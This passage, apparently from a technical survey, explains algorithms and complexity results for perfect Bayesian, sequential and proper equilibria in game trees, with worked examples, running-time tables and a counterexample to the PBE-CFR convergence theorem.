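| Kuhn poker | 55 | 0.001 s | 0.08 s | 0.03 s | 0.08 s | 0.006 s |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 1,936 | 0.06 s | 36 min | 37 s | 2.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 9,376 | 0.4 s | over 6 h | 28 min | 7 s | 61 s |
| Leduc, 9 ranks | 55,216 | 4.9 s | over 6 h | over 6 h | 52 s | 23 min |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 54,421 | 1 min | over 6 h | over 6 h | 3.4 min | 2.5 min |

The older methods failed for different reasons. The symbolic method was slowed by comparing polynomials and was hard to start from a known Nash equilibrium. The tiny-ε method used an ε of around 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³ for Leduc poker with five ranks. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent a number that small, so the solver had to use exact fractions with enormous numbers of digits. The new method stopped at an ε of 1/2,560. For extensive-form perfect equilibrium, where the tiny numbers are in the coefficients, the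 tiny-ε method didn't finish even three-rank Leduc poker within six hours.

A refined equilibrium still takes longer to compute than a Nash equilibrium. In the largest Leduc game, the new method took about 11 times as long for a quasi-perfect equilibrium and more than 280 times as long for an extensive-form perfect one. Farina and colleagues did not test general-sum games. Solving one would mean replacing the linear program with a linear complementarity problem, and polynomial time would no longer be guaranteed.

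### Following a path with any number of players

With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions in sequence form are no longer linear, because each player's expected payoff contains products of the other players' sequence probabilities. Lemke's algorithm therefore does not apply. Numerical methods instead start from a simple game with a known solution, gradually transform that game into the original one, and track the solution as it changes.

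One such method uses quantal response equilibrium, a model by McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in which players choose better actions more often but never choose any action with probability zero. At information set I, the probability of action a is

σ(a | I) = exp(κ · u(a)) / Σ exp(κ · u(b)), summed over all actions b at I,

where u(a) is the believed utility of a. When κ is zero, players choose every action with equal probability. As κ grows, they respond more and more strongly to differences in payoff. Play reaches every information set at every finite κ, so Bayes' rule always applies. In 2010, Theodore Turocy turned this model into an algorithm that starts at κ = 0 and follows the solution as κ increases. The path approaches a sequential equilibrium, and Gambit includes an implementation.

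In the game with Out, A and B, the path leads to the solution in which player 2 always chooses F. Player 2's strategy approaches its limit faster than the belief does. At κ = 10, player 2 chooses F with probability 0.965 and assigns probability 0.67 to A. At κ = 100, these probabilities are 0.9993 and 0.54, and in the limit they are 1 and 1/2.

The method is also slow to converge when players randomize. The formula implies that, for two actions a and b,

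u(a) − u(b) = ln(σ(a)/σ(b)) / κ.

In an exact equilibrium, a player who randomizes between two actions must be indifferent between them. When κ is 1,000, the payoffs of two actions played with probabilities 5/7 and 2/7 still differ by about 0.0009, and making this gap ten times smaller requires a κ ten times as large. Turocy's algorithm works with the logarithms of the probabilities, which go to minus infinity for actions that players stop using, so the path is unbounded and harder to follow to the end.

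Cao and Dang compared Gambit's results with exact solutions for two small games. One game has a unique sequential equilibrium in which two of the probabilities are 2/7 (about 0.285714) and 1/8. Gambit returned 0.284830 and 0.125367. Miltersen and Sørensen had earlier reported the more serious problem that rounding errors sometimes kept Gambit's routine from finding any sequential equilibrium.

Cao and Dang's own method follows a path from t = 1 to t = 0. At each information set, the player maximizes

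(1 − t) · (believed utility) − t · Σ σ(a) ln(σ(a)/σ⁰(a)), summed over all actions a,

where σ⁰ is a fully mixed starting strategy chosen by the user. The sum measures how far the player's strategy has moved from the starting one. At t = 1, only this distance counts, so everyone plays σ⁰. As t falls, payoffs matter more. The method also adds small mistakes to the strategies, which vanish with t.

If σ⁰ gives all actions equal probability, the solution of this problem is the quantal response formula with κ = (1 − t)/t. But Cao and Dang change the variables so that the path stays in a bounded region. The program can then continue until t is below 0.00001, where κ is about 100,000. In the example above, it returned 0.285710 and 0.125000.

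Cao and Dang show that, after almost any tiny adjustment to the equations, a smooth path leads from the starting strategy to a sequential equilibrium. The program follows this path by repeatedly taking a short step in its current direction and then correcting the resulting error. They tested two versions on random general-sum games, ten for each size. The table gives the times for the faster version.

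| Players | Information sets | Average time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 65 s | 50 to 97 s |
| 2 | 128 | 11 min | 6 to 21 min |
| 3 | 32 | 4 min | 2 to 8 min |
| 5 | 12 | 3 min | 1 to 10 min |
| 7 | 16 | 37 min | 10 min to 2.3 h |

These games are far smaller than the largest zero-sum games that Farina and colleagues solved, which have thousands of information sets. The times vary widely among games of the same size because some paths take many more steps than others.

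The program returns decimal approximations of a single equilibrium. An exact test would reject 0.285710 in place of 2/7, because the other player would no longer be indifferent. A user who needs an exact solution can use the decimals to guess which actions have positive probability, solve the resulting equations and then test the result.

Cao and Dang also show how to reach sequential equilibria that are not perfect. They introduce a tolerance γ and require a player to keep an action's probability at or below ε only if its believed utility is more than γ below the best. They let ε go to zero first and then γ, and prove that the resulting limits are exactly the sequential equilibria. In the poker example, raising with the ace is better than calling only because player 2 might call the raise by mistake. Once mistakes are rare enough, this advantage is smaller than γ, so player 1 may still call.

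### Finding every sequential equilibrium

Each of the methods so far returns one equilibrium, so a user may not know whether others exist. Graf and colleagues use a single system of polynomial equations and inequalities to describe every sequential equilibrium of a game. The unknowns are the action probabilities and the beliefs.

For player 2 in the game with Out, A and B, the optimality conditions amount to

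f · (1 − 2μ) ≤ 0 and (1 − f) · (2μ − 1) ≤ 0.

The first allows F only if μ is at least 1/2, and the second allows C only if μ is at most 1/2. Similar conditions for player 1 rule out both entries and require f to be at least 1/3. Consistency adds the equation

μ · σ(B) = (1 − μ) · σ(A),

which is Bayes' rule without the division. Player 1 never enters, so this equation does not restrict μ. The solutions form two families:

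- f is at least 1/3 but less than 1, and μ is 1/2.
- f is 1, and μ is anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

Bayes' rule is not enough when several players hold beliefs about the same unexpected move. In Bonanno's game with actions a, b and c, players 2 and 3 must agree on the odds between a and b, which gives the additional equation

μ₂(a) · μ₃(b) = μ₂(b) · μ₃(a).

Graf and colleagues build on work by Kohlberg and Reny to generate a finite list of such equations that fully captures consistency. They solve the system with cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a general method for polynomial equations and inequalities. This method describes the solutions as a list of ranges, where the range for each unknown may depend on the values chosen for earlier ones. A user can leave some payoffs or chance probabilities as letters and see how the equilibria depend on them.

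Both stages can take too long. To generate the consistency equations, the program may have to examine up to 3ᴹ cases, where M is the number of actions plus the number of pairs of nodes that share an information set. The game with Out, A and B has five actions and one such pair, which gives at most 729 cases. With 20 actions and ten pairs, the maximum is about 200 trillion. The program can skip many cases, but not enough to make large games manageable. The time to solve the resulting system grows doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

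The largest examples that Graf and colleagues report solving are small signaling games and Selten's Horse, a three-player game in which each player has one information set. Even Selten's Horse has infinitely many sequential equilibria. Cao and Dang, who worked them out by hand, report that each of the first two players takes the same action in every equilibrium, but the third can choose one of two actions with any probability from 0 to 1/4. A path-following program would return only one of these equilibria.

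## How hard the search is in the worst case

Exact methods for finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) can take exponentially many steps, but so can Lemke's algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium. These running times don't settle which problem is harder, because someone may find a better algorithm for either. Complexity theorists compare problems by whether a fast algorithm for one would yield a fast algorithm for the other. By this standard, finding one PBE and finding one Nash equilibrium are equally hard for games written out as trees.

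### Problems that always have a solution

Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the hard part is finding one. NP-hardness, which describes several of the checking problems above, is the wrong measure here because NP concerns yes-or-no questions.

The class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, covers many search problems of this kind. It is defined by a problem on a finite graph in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The graph is too large to write down, but a short program can calculate any node's neighbors. We are given a starting node with an arrow out and none in, and have to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the starting node cannot return to a node it has already visited without giving that node a second incoming arrow, or the starting node a first one. But the path may be extremely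 long, since a graph whose nodes have labels of 100 binary digits can have about 10³⁰ nodes.

A problem is in PPAD if it can be translated in polynomial time into End-of-the-Line, the problem of finding another path end in a graph made up of directed paths and cycles, given one path end. It is PPAD-complete if every other problem in PPAD can also be translated into it in polynomial time. Lemke's algorithm follows a similar path, with only one way forward at each step and a length that may be exponential. Most complexity theorists expect that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, although even a proof that P differs from NP would not establish this.

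PPAD problems are also unlikely to be NP-hard. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* that an NP-hard PPAD problem would imply NP = coNP, which few researchers believe. Roughly, if finding an equilibrium were NP-hard, we could translate a logical formula into a game and use any equilibrium of that game to tell whether the formula has a solution. If the formula had none, the equilibrium would be a short proof of that, but some unsolvable formulas probably have no such proof.

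Etessami uses an equivalent definition of PPAD based on fixed points. A fixed point of a function F is a point x with F(x) = x, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees one for every continuous function that maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself. PPAD corresponds to finding fixed points of functions built from addition, maximum and multiplication by constants. One example is F(x) = 1 − x/2 on the interval from 0 to 1, whose fixed point is 2/3. Such functions always have a fixed point whose coordinates are fractions of manageable length.

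The class FIXP also allows unknowns to multiply and divide one another. The function F(x) = 1 − x² maps the same interval into itself, but its fixed point there, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, is irrational. An ordinary computer can't print such a number in full, so problems in the class FIXP_a require only a point within a given tolerance δ of a true fixed point.

Which of the two classes applies depends on whether the game has two players or more. When two players move simultaneously, the expected payoff from an action is linear in the opponent's probabilities. With three players, it contains products of the other two players' probabilities, and some games have only Nash equilibria that involve irrational numbers. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player simultaneous-move game is PPAD-complete. Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that approximating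 one with three or more players is FIXP_a-complete.

### Small regret does not mean a nearby equilibrium

With three or more players, "approximating an equilibrium" can mean either finding strategies from which no player can gain much by deviating, or finding strategies whose probabilities are all close to those of a true equilibrium.

Suppose a player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0.999. Always choosing 0.999 gives a regret of only 0.001, but this strategy is as far as possible from the only equilibrium, in which the player always chooses 1.

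Here a slightly stricter limit on regret would solve the problem. In some three-player games, the limit has to be absurdly strict. The following equations, which are not themselves a game, show why products of unknowns have this effect:

x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁², …, x₁₀ = x₉², and x₁₀ = 0.

The only exact solution sets every unknown to zero. But if x₀ is 1/2 and each later number up to x₁₀ is the square of the one before, only the last equation fails, by 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹. So x₀ can still be off by 1/2 when the error in one equation is that small. With n squarings, the last equation fails by 2 to the power −2ⁿ, which takes about 2ⁿ binary digits to write down.

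Etessami and Yannakakis showed that three-player games can behave this way. In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) proved that this can happen even if all three players always receive the same payoff, so conflict between them isn't the cause.

Finding a profile with small ex-ante regret is also easier than getting close to a true equilibrium. The first problem is in PPAD for any number of players, whereas the second may not even be in NP. Etessami points out that if the second were in NP, even for three players and any fixed distance below 1/2, then PosSLP would be too. PosSLP asks whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number, which is harder than it sounds because repeated multiplication can make the numbers exponentially long. Placing the second problem in NP would therefore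 resolve what Etessami describes as long-standing open problems.

### The sandwich argument

The claim that PBE is no harder and no easier to find than Nash equilibrium rests on two comparisons.

The first uses sequential equilibrium, which satisfies all the definitions of PBE for finite games discussed above. An algorithm that finds a sequential equilibrium therefore also finds a PBE, so finding a PBE is no harder than finding a sequential equilibrium.

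The second comparison uses the fact that every PBE, without its beliefs, is a Nash equilibrium. To apply known results about simultaneous-move games, we write each such game as a tree in which the players move in turn without seeing earlier choices. For two players with three actions each, the tree has 13 nodes: one for player 1, three for player 2 and nine end points. If every player has at least two actions, the tree has fewer than twice as many nodes as the payoff table has cells.

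In this tree, each player has one information set, and play always reaches it. Bayes' rule therefore determines every belief, and sequential rationality requires only that each player best respond to the others. A strategy profile is therefore part of a PBE exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. A fast algorithm for PBE would find Nash equilibria of simultaneous-move games just as fast, so the known hardness results for Nash equilibrium also apply to PBE.

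In the worst case, finding a sequential equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. With two players, this follows from Miltersen and Sørensen's version of Lemke's algorithm, which puts the problem in PPAD. For three or more players, Etessami proved in 2014 (final version published in 2021) that approximating a sequential equilibrium is FIXP_a-complete. Approximating here means finding action probabilities and beliefs that are all within δ of their values in a single exact sequential equilibrium.

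| Task | Nash equilibrium | PBE |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, exact | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Two players, general-sum, exact | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more players, small regret | PPAD-complete (ex-ante regret) | PPAD-complete (local regret at every information set) |
| Three or more players, close to a true equilibrium | FIXP_a-complete | FIXP_a-complete |

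The argument covers weak PBE, simple PBE, Bonanno's PBE and the versions based on plain consistency or strategic independence, since they all lie between sequential and Nash equilibrium. Their different consistency rules do not change the worst-case class. The argument applies only to finding any one solution, however. An algorithm for sequential equilibrium does not help find a PBE that is not a sequential equilibrium.

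### A fixed point without the exponential table

Results about simultaneous-move games can be applied to a game tree by converting it into a payoff table, but the table can be exponentially larger than the tree. Etessami's proof avoids writing out the table.

It starts from the agent normal form, an idea from Harold Kuhn and Selten. Each information set gets its own agent, which chooses the action there and receives the same payoff as the player it acts for. The payoff table for these agents can be exponentially large too, but calculating an expected payoff takes only one term for each end point of the tree.

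The construction then defines a function that takes one profile of behaviour strategies and returns another. At each information set, let x(a) be the current probability of action a, and let v(a) be the player's expected payoff from the start of the game if they switched to a at that set and changed nothing else. The new probability is

F(x)(a) = max(x(a) + v(a) − t, ε),

where the number t makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and ε is a small minimum probability.

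For example, an information set might have two actions with payoffs of 0.3 and 0.1, with ε equal to 0.01 and starting probabilities of 0.5 each. Adding the payoffs to the probabilities gives 0.8 and 0.6, so t must be 0.2, and the new probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which favor the better action. If the payoffs stay the same, the strategy stops changing only at 0.99 and 0.01, where t is 0.3. In a real game, the payoffs change along with everyone's strategies, so applying the function repeatedly need not converge, even though Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists.

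At a fixed point, any action with probability above ε has payoff v(a) = t, and no action has a payoff above t. Players therefore use inferior actions only with the minimum probability. Because every action has positive probability, the construction can add the beliefs as unknowns and calculate them by Bayes' rule without dividing by zero.

An earlier proof had trouble with that division. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Alex Fabrikant and Papadimitriou published a result on Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium in game trees. Etessami reports that their proof sketch assumed that any strategy profile determines a probability distribution over the nodes of every information set, which is false for sets that play never reaches. They sent him a correction, but his own proof does not depend on it.

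The last step is to choose ε small enough that every fixed point is close to a true sequential equilibrium. Etessami's bound on the required ε is doubly exponentially small, with far too many digits to write out. But FIXP allows multiplication, so a short calculation can produce it by repeated squaring. Thirty squarings raise the starting number to a power of more than a billion. With this ε, every fixed point is within δ/2 of a sequential equilibrium, so approximating the fixed point to within δ/2 gives a total accuracy of δ.

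### Whether "almost" equilibria control local regret

Etessami also studies a less demanding goal that avoids the enormous numbers. In a δ-almost ε-perfect equilibrium, every action has positive probability, and any action with probability above ε has a payoff within δ of the best available at that information set. Finding one is PPAD-complete for any number of players. He proposes defining an almost sequential equilibrium as such a profile together with the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives.

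Like ex-ante regret, that definition measures payoffs from the start of the game, so it allows large local regret. In the entry game, let δ be 0.01 and ε be 0.001. Player 1 takes each route with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays out, and player 2 fights with probability 0.999. Player 2 would gain only 0.003 by switching to Accommodate, so the profile meets the definition, although player 2's local regret after entry is almost 1.5.

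A much smaller tolerance solves the problem. If every action and chance move has probability at least ε₀, and no path has more than H moves, play reaches every information set with probability at least ε₀ᴴ. An ex-ante gain of at most δ′ then means a gain of at most δ′/ε₀ᴴ after the set has been reached. Etessami chooses ε₀ in proportion to the accuracy δ that he wants, and sets

δ′ = ε₀ᴴ⁺¹/(H + 1).

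He uses this choice to prove that the result is almost subgame perfect, but two steps of the proof together establish something stronger, that local regret is at most δ at every information set. The first step shows that, once play has reached an information set, every action played with more than a tiny probability is nearly optimal. The second works backward through each player's information sets and shows that the player can't gain more than δ by changing plan from any of them onward.

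If ε₀ is 10⁻⁶ and no path has more than five moves, the tolerance δ′ is about 10⁻³⁷, which takes a few dozen digits to write. The number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game, so the problem stays in PPAD.

Etessami's version for quasi-perfect equilibrium bounds local regret without this adjustment, because it already compares payoffs conditional on reaching the information set. It lets the player choose the best continuation after each action. If a player can have at most k more moves, including the current one, with at most A actions at each and payoffs that differ by at most M, the gain from changing plan is at most

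k · (δ + A · ε · M).

The term A · ε · M covers actions that may be very bad but that the player takes with probability at most ε. With k = 5, A = 3, M = 10, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.02.

Under either version, finding strategies with small local regret at every information set and beliefs that follow exactly from Bayes' rule is therefore in PPAD. With three or more players, these strategies and beliefs may still be far from any true PBE.

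### Where the comparison changes

Both concepts are easier to compute in two-player zero-sum games. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) lists eight refinements, including sequential equilibrium, that earlier algorithms compute in polynomial time in such games. It adds a ninth, extensive-form proper equilibrium, in which players make worse mistakes less often at each information set. With three actions, for example, the probabilities might be proportional to 1, ε and ε², from best to worst. Ten actions can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but Ganzfried's linear program represents all the rankings with 100 additional variables per information set.

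The jump from polynomial time to PPAD-completeness thus comes from allowing general-sum payoffs. Requiring beliefs and sequential rationality adds no such jump.

The difficulty jumps in a different way if the user wants an equilibrium with a particular property. In the entry game, suppose we want the players' payoffs to add up to at least 3. The equilibrium (In1, Accommodate) qualifies, with a total of exactly 3, but no equilibrium reaches a total of 4. The guarantee that an equilibrium exists no longer helps, because that equilibrium may not meet the target.

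This question is NP-complete for Nash equilibrium in two-player simultaneous-move games. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the question is ∃R-complete for Nash equilibrium in game trees with any number of players. Testing whether given strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium is equally hard with three or more players.

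Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that meets a payoff target is at least as hard for PBE as for Nash equilibrium, because the two concepts coincide in trees for simultaneous-move games. The problem is also no harder for sequential equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium. We can write the conditions for a sequential equilibrium as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, and add the payoff target as another inequality. The unknowns are the action probabilities, the beliefs, and the labels and weights that test consistency. The same method works for Bonanno's PBE, with numerical ranks for the nodes in place of the labels. Refining Nash equilibrium can change the answer for a particular game by removing the only equilibrium that meets the target, but it does not move the problem to a harder complexity class.

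### A refinement that can be harder

The sandwich argument works for PBE because sequential equilibrium, though stricter than Nash equilibrium, is no harder to find in the worst case. This was not guaranteed, since a stricter concept can be harder to find. Proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, is an example.

A proper equilibrium is a limit, as ε goes to zero, of fully mixed strategies in which worse mistakes are much rarer, so that if one complete plan is worse for a player than another, it is at most ε times as likely. Eric van Damme showed in 1984 that every proper equilibrium gives a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the game tree, so with suitable beliefs it also gives a PBE. Computing a proper equilibrium is difficult because a player may have exponentially many plans to rank. Zhang and colleagues show that the standard way of assigning mistake probabilities leads to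 a #P-hard calculation, one at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

The algorithm avoids ranking the complete plans. The first example is a player with three independent yes-or-no decisions, where a mistake lowers the payoff by 1 in the first, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The algorithm sorts only these three losses and gives the mistakes total probabilities of ε, ε² and ε³. It does not enumerate the eight complete plans, but a suitable distribution over them must exist.

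The plan with the first two mistakes, which costs 3, must be much more common than the plan with only the third, which costs 4. If mistakes were independent, both plans would have a probability of about ε³. But the player can make the first two mistakes together with a probability between ε² and ε³, and make each of them alone slightly less often, so that each mistake's total probability stays the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that adjustments like this can always put the plans in the right order. With 20 decisions, the algorithm therefore sorts 20 costs instead of ranking over a million plans.

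A more general version of the method works for all game trees. Finding a proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXP_a-complete with three or more, the same as for Nash equilibrium. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) had already proved the same completeness results for quasi-proper equilibrium, a concept between proper and quasi-perfect equilibrium.

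Finding a proper equilibrium becomes NP-hard in general polytope games, even with two players. In these games, each player chooses a point from a region defined by linear inequalities, and the region's corners are the player's pure strategies. Game trees are a special case because realization plans form such a region. Zhang and colleagues call polytope games the first natural class of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than Nash equilibrium.

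PBE is defined on game trees, where even proper equilibrium is only as hard to find as Nash equilibrium in the worst case, so this doesn't make PBE harder to find. It does show that the equal difficulty depends on the structure of the tree.

Deciding whether given strategies form a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even in two-player simultaneous-move games, although finding one is in PPAD. An algorithm that finds one can keep its mistake probabilities as expressions in ε, which prove that the answer is correct. Someone given only the final strategies does not have this proof.

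### Why equal class does not mean equal running time

Two problems that are complete for the same class can be translated into each other in polynomial time, but the translation can make the input much larger. Suppose an algorithm for Nash equilibrium takes 1.01ⁿ steps on a game of size n, or about 21,000 steps at size 1,000. If translating a PBE problem of size 1,000 into a Nash problem squares its size, the algorithm has to solve a game of size 1,000,000. The number of steps then has more than 4,300 digits, so the translation is useless in practice.

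The same procedure can be fast for one equilibrium concept and slow for another, even when both belong to the same complexity class. Anagnostides and colleagues studied potential games, in which a single function rises by exactly as much as a player gains from changing strategy. If players take turns switching to better strategies, they eventually reach an equilibrium in which no one randomizes. In some of these games, they reach a Nash equilibrium after polynomially many switches but need exponentially many to reach a perfect equilibrium, which takes small mistakes into account. In others, the reverse is true. Finding an equilibrium without randomization is nevertheless complete for the same class under both concepts. That class, PLS, covers problems of step-by-step improvement.

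Polynomial time leaves room for large differences too, as Farina and colleagues' running times for zero-sum poker games showed.

For all these classes, the input size is the size of the complete game tree. A card game whose rules fit on a page can have a tree with more nodes than any computer can store, and then even a polynomial-time algorithm is impractical.

The proof that approximating a sequential equilibrium is in FIXP_a does not give a practical algorithm, because calculating with its doubly exponentially small ε would require storing exponentially many digits. Etessami considers the almost equilibria more promising. A computer could find them by following a path through a fine grid of strategy profiles, a method Herbert Scarf developed for fixed points. Etessami calls this approach potentially "reasonably practical" but leaves implementing and testing it to others.

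## Approximating an equilibrium in larger games

Two recent algorithms search for approximate perfect Bayesian equilibria in general-sum games that exact methods cannot solve. PBE-CFR adapts counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to any two-player game tree. The other handles auctions with several rounds, where values and bids can be any real number, so the game has no finite tree.

### How PBE-CFR works

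CFR gives little or no weight to decisions that play rarely reaches. Konicki and colleagues remove this weighting. At every information set I, PBE-CFR calculates regret as if play had already arrived there, using a belief μᵗ that it updates in every round t:

R(I, a) = (1/T) · Σ [Uᵢ(σᵗ, μᵗ | I, a) − Uᵢ(σᵗ, μᵗ | I)], summed over rounds 1 to T.

The first term is the believed utility of taking action a at I and following σᵗ afterwards. The algorithm goes as follows:

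1. Give all actions at an information set equal probability, and all its nodes equal belief.
2. Go through the tree and add each action's current regret to its running total.
3. Choose the next strategies by regret matching.
4. Build a new plausibility order from those strategies. Use Bayes' rule at information sets that they reach, and divide the probability equally among the most plausible nodes at the others.
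5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. Then average each action's probability over the rounds, counting every round equally, and calculate the final beliefs from the average strategies as in step 4.

This description is a better guide for programming step 4 than the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode counts a node among the most plausible only if the same information set contains a less plausible node, so when all the nodes tie, it gives each a belief of zero.

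Dropping the weights fixes CFR's failure in the game with the moves stop, d, e, g and b. In that game, CFR kept player 2 on the wrong action, d, and returned an equal mix of g and b at the last decision. PBE-CFR keeps updating both decisions even after player 1 has settled on stop. Player 2 switches to e by the fourth round, and after 1,000 rounds the average strategies assign probability 0.0005 to b and 0.00175 to d, the two bad actions.

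### A gap in the convergence proof

Konicki and colleagues state a convergence theorem for two-player zero-sum games only. According to the theorem, the local regret of the returned assessment at I is at most

Δ · A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs and A is the number of actions at I.

The first of the proof's two main steps shows that the regret R(I, a), averaged over the rounds, obeys this bound. This is correct, and it also holds in general-sum games, because regret matching works for any bounded sequence of payoffs. The second step is the claim that the average strategy's local regret is no greater than the average regret, which Konicki and colleagues say is true "by definition". But the two quantities differ, because the average regret is calculated using each round's own beliefs and later play, while the local regret is calculated for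 a single strategy with a single belief.

*Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) notes that CFR's weighted average is a plain average of the realization plans. This lets CFR take a similar step in zero-sum games, where the two players' payoffs cancel. PBE-CFR averages action probabilities instead, and its players evaluate their payoffs at different information sets with different beliefs, so the payoffs don't cancel. Even for CFR, the guarantee at individual information sets in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* applies to the sequence of strategies played over the rounds, which can be correlated, not to the average strategies.

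The following zero-sum game shows that the theorem is false as stated. Player 1 chooses Out, A or B. If player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 then chooses F or C without knowing which. The table gives the amount that player 1 pays player 2.

| | F | C |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 12 |

Player 1 should stay out, since entering lowers its payoff by at least 1. Let μ be the probability player 2 assigns to an entrant having chosen A. F is better for player 2 when μ is above 2/3, and C is better when μ is below 2/3. An algorithm therefore only has to return a belief and a response that is optimal under that belief.

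PBE-CFR does not. In the first round, Out, A and B cost player 1 an average of 0, 2 and 10, so their regrets are 4, 2 and −6, and the second-round probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The run continues like this:

| Round | Out | A | B | F | C | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13/17 | 4/17 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
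| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 and later | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

From round 4 on, player 1 stays out and step 4 sets player 2's belief to 1/2. C is the better response to that belief, so player 2 gradually moves to C and stays there. But the final belief comes from player 1's average strategy. Over the whole run, the probabilities of A sum to 46/51 and those of B to 17/51, so Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 46/63, or about 0.73. At that belief, F has an expected payoff of 4.35 and C has 3.97, yet the returned strategy puts almost all its probability on C.

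The local regret is about 0.38 however long the algorithm runs. After 10,000 rounds, the average regret at this information set is 0.0003 and the theorem's bound is 0.24.

### Beliefs left over from the first rounds

The uniform start explains this failure. Because the first round gives every action positive probability, so does the average. At an information set with A actions, each action has an average probability of at least 1/(A · T) after T rounds. The average strategies therefore reach every information set with positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines every final belief. The rule of equal division among the most plausible nodes affects what the players learn during the run, but it isn't used to calculate the final beliefs.

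If the players abandon a part of the tree early, the final beliefs there depend only on the few rounds before that. More rounds make the leftover probabilities smaller without changing their ratio, which stays at 46 to 17 in the example.

The pseudocode for step 2 starts its running total of strategies in the second round, which leaves out the uniform first round. This makes the result worse in the example, where the final belief in A becomes 1. F then yields 3 and C yields 1, so the local regret approaches 2.

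Leaving out the uniform round can also help, as it does in the beer-quiche game. There, PBE-CFR settles on the beer equilibrium after five rounds, with the receiver fighting anyone who eats quiche. Before that, the weak type's probabilities of eating quiche add up to 4 and the strong type's to 0.5. The final belief that a quiche eater is weak is then

0.1 × 4 / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.47.

This belief that the sender is weak is just below the 1/2 needed to justify a fight, so a local regret of about 0.06 remains. Without the uniform round, only weak senders have ever eaten quiche, so the belief is 1 and fighting is optimal.

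In both games, once we round the tiny probabilities to zero, the strategies are part of an equilibrium with suitable beliefs. A belief of 1/2 supports staying out and responding with C, and a higher belief that quiche eaters are weak supports pooling on beer. A user can therefore keep the strategies and search for beliefs that support them, which takes polynomial time for two-player sequential equilibrium.

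Another approach has players respond to the average strategy while the algorithm is running. Ju, Fang and Luo (2024), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, do this with Belief Update Fictitious Play. In each round, every player finds a best response to the current averages, using beliefs derived from those averages by Bayes' rule, and then moves their own average slightly toward that response. This works in the zero-sum example if the averages start out uniform. Player 1's best response is always Out, so the probabilities of A and B shrink at the same rate, player 2's belief stays at 1/2, and player 2 moves toward C.

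The general convergence proof by Ju and colleagues also has a gap. It requires the sum of certain errors over long stretches of play to vanish, but they show only that each error vanishes. Because the stretches get longer, the sum need not shrink. In a version of Leduc poker, their method earned 48.53% more than CFR against opponents who made poor choices. That is evidence of better play after mistakes, but it does not measure local regret.

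### Tests on generated games

Konicki and colleagues tested PBE-CFR on about 2,000 two-player general-sum games, to which their theorem would not apply even if it were correct. The games came from policy space response oracles (PSRO), a procedure for studying games that are too large to write out but that a computer can simulate. PSRO starts with a small model of the game and repeats three steps:

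1. Solve the current model.
2. For each player, train a neural network in the simulator to respond as well as possible to that solution.
3. Add the new strategies to the model and run simulations to estimate their payoffs.

Konicki and colleagues use a version that keeps the model as a game tree. In each iteration, it adds new actions at a limited number of information sets, favoring those where the trained response gains the most.

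The simulated game is related to Goofspiel and has several stages. In each stage, chance draws an outcome that neither player sees. Player 1 then acts, and player 2 sees the action and responds. Each combination of outcome and actions gives each player a random reward between 0 and 10, which becomes public at the end of the stage. One version has four possible outcomes and three stages, and produced about 1,200 models. The other has five outcomes and four stages, and produced about 800.

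For each model, Konicki and colleagues calculated the local regret at every information set and recorded the largest value. The table shows the average of these maxima, next to what it would be if regret fell in proportion to 1/√T from its level at 500 rounds.

| Rounds | Four outcomes, measured | At a 1/√T rate | Five outcomes, measured | At a 1/√T rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 | 0.0113 |
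| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0074 | 0.0099 | 0.0080 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 | 0.0057 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0033 | 0.0096 | 0.0036 |

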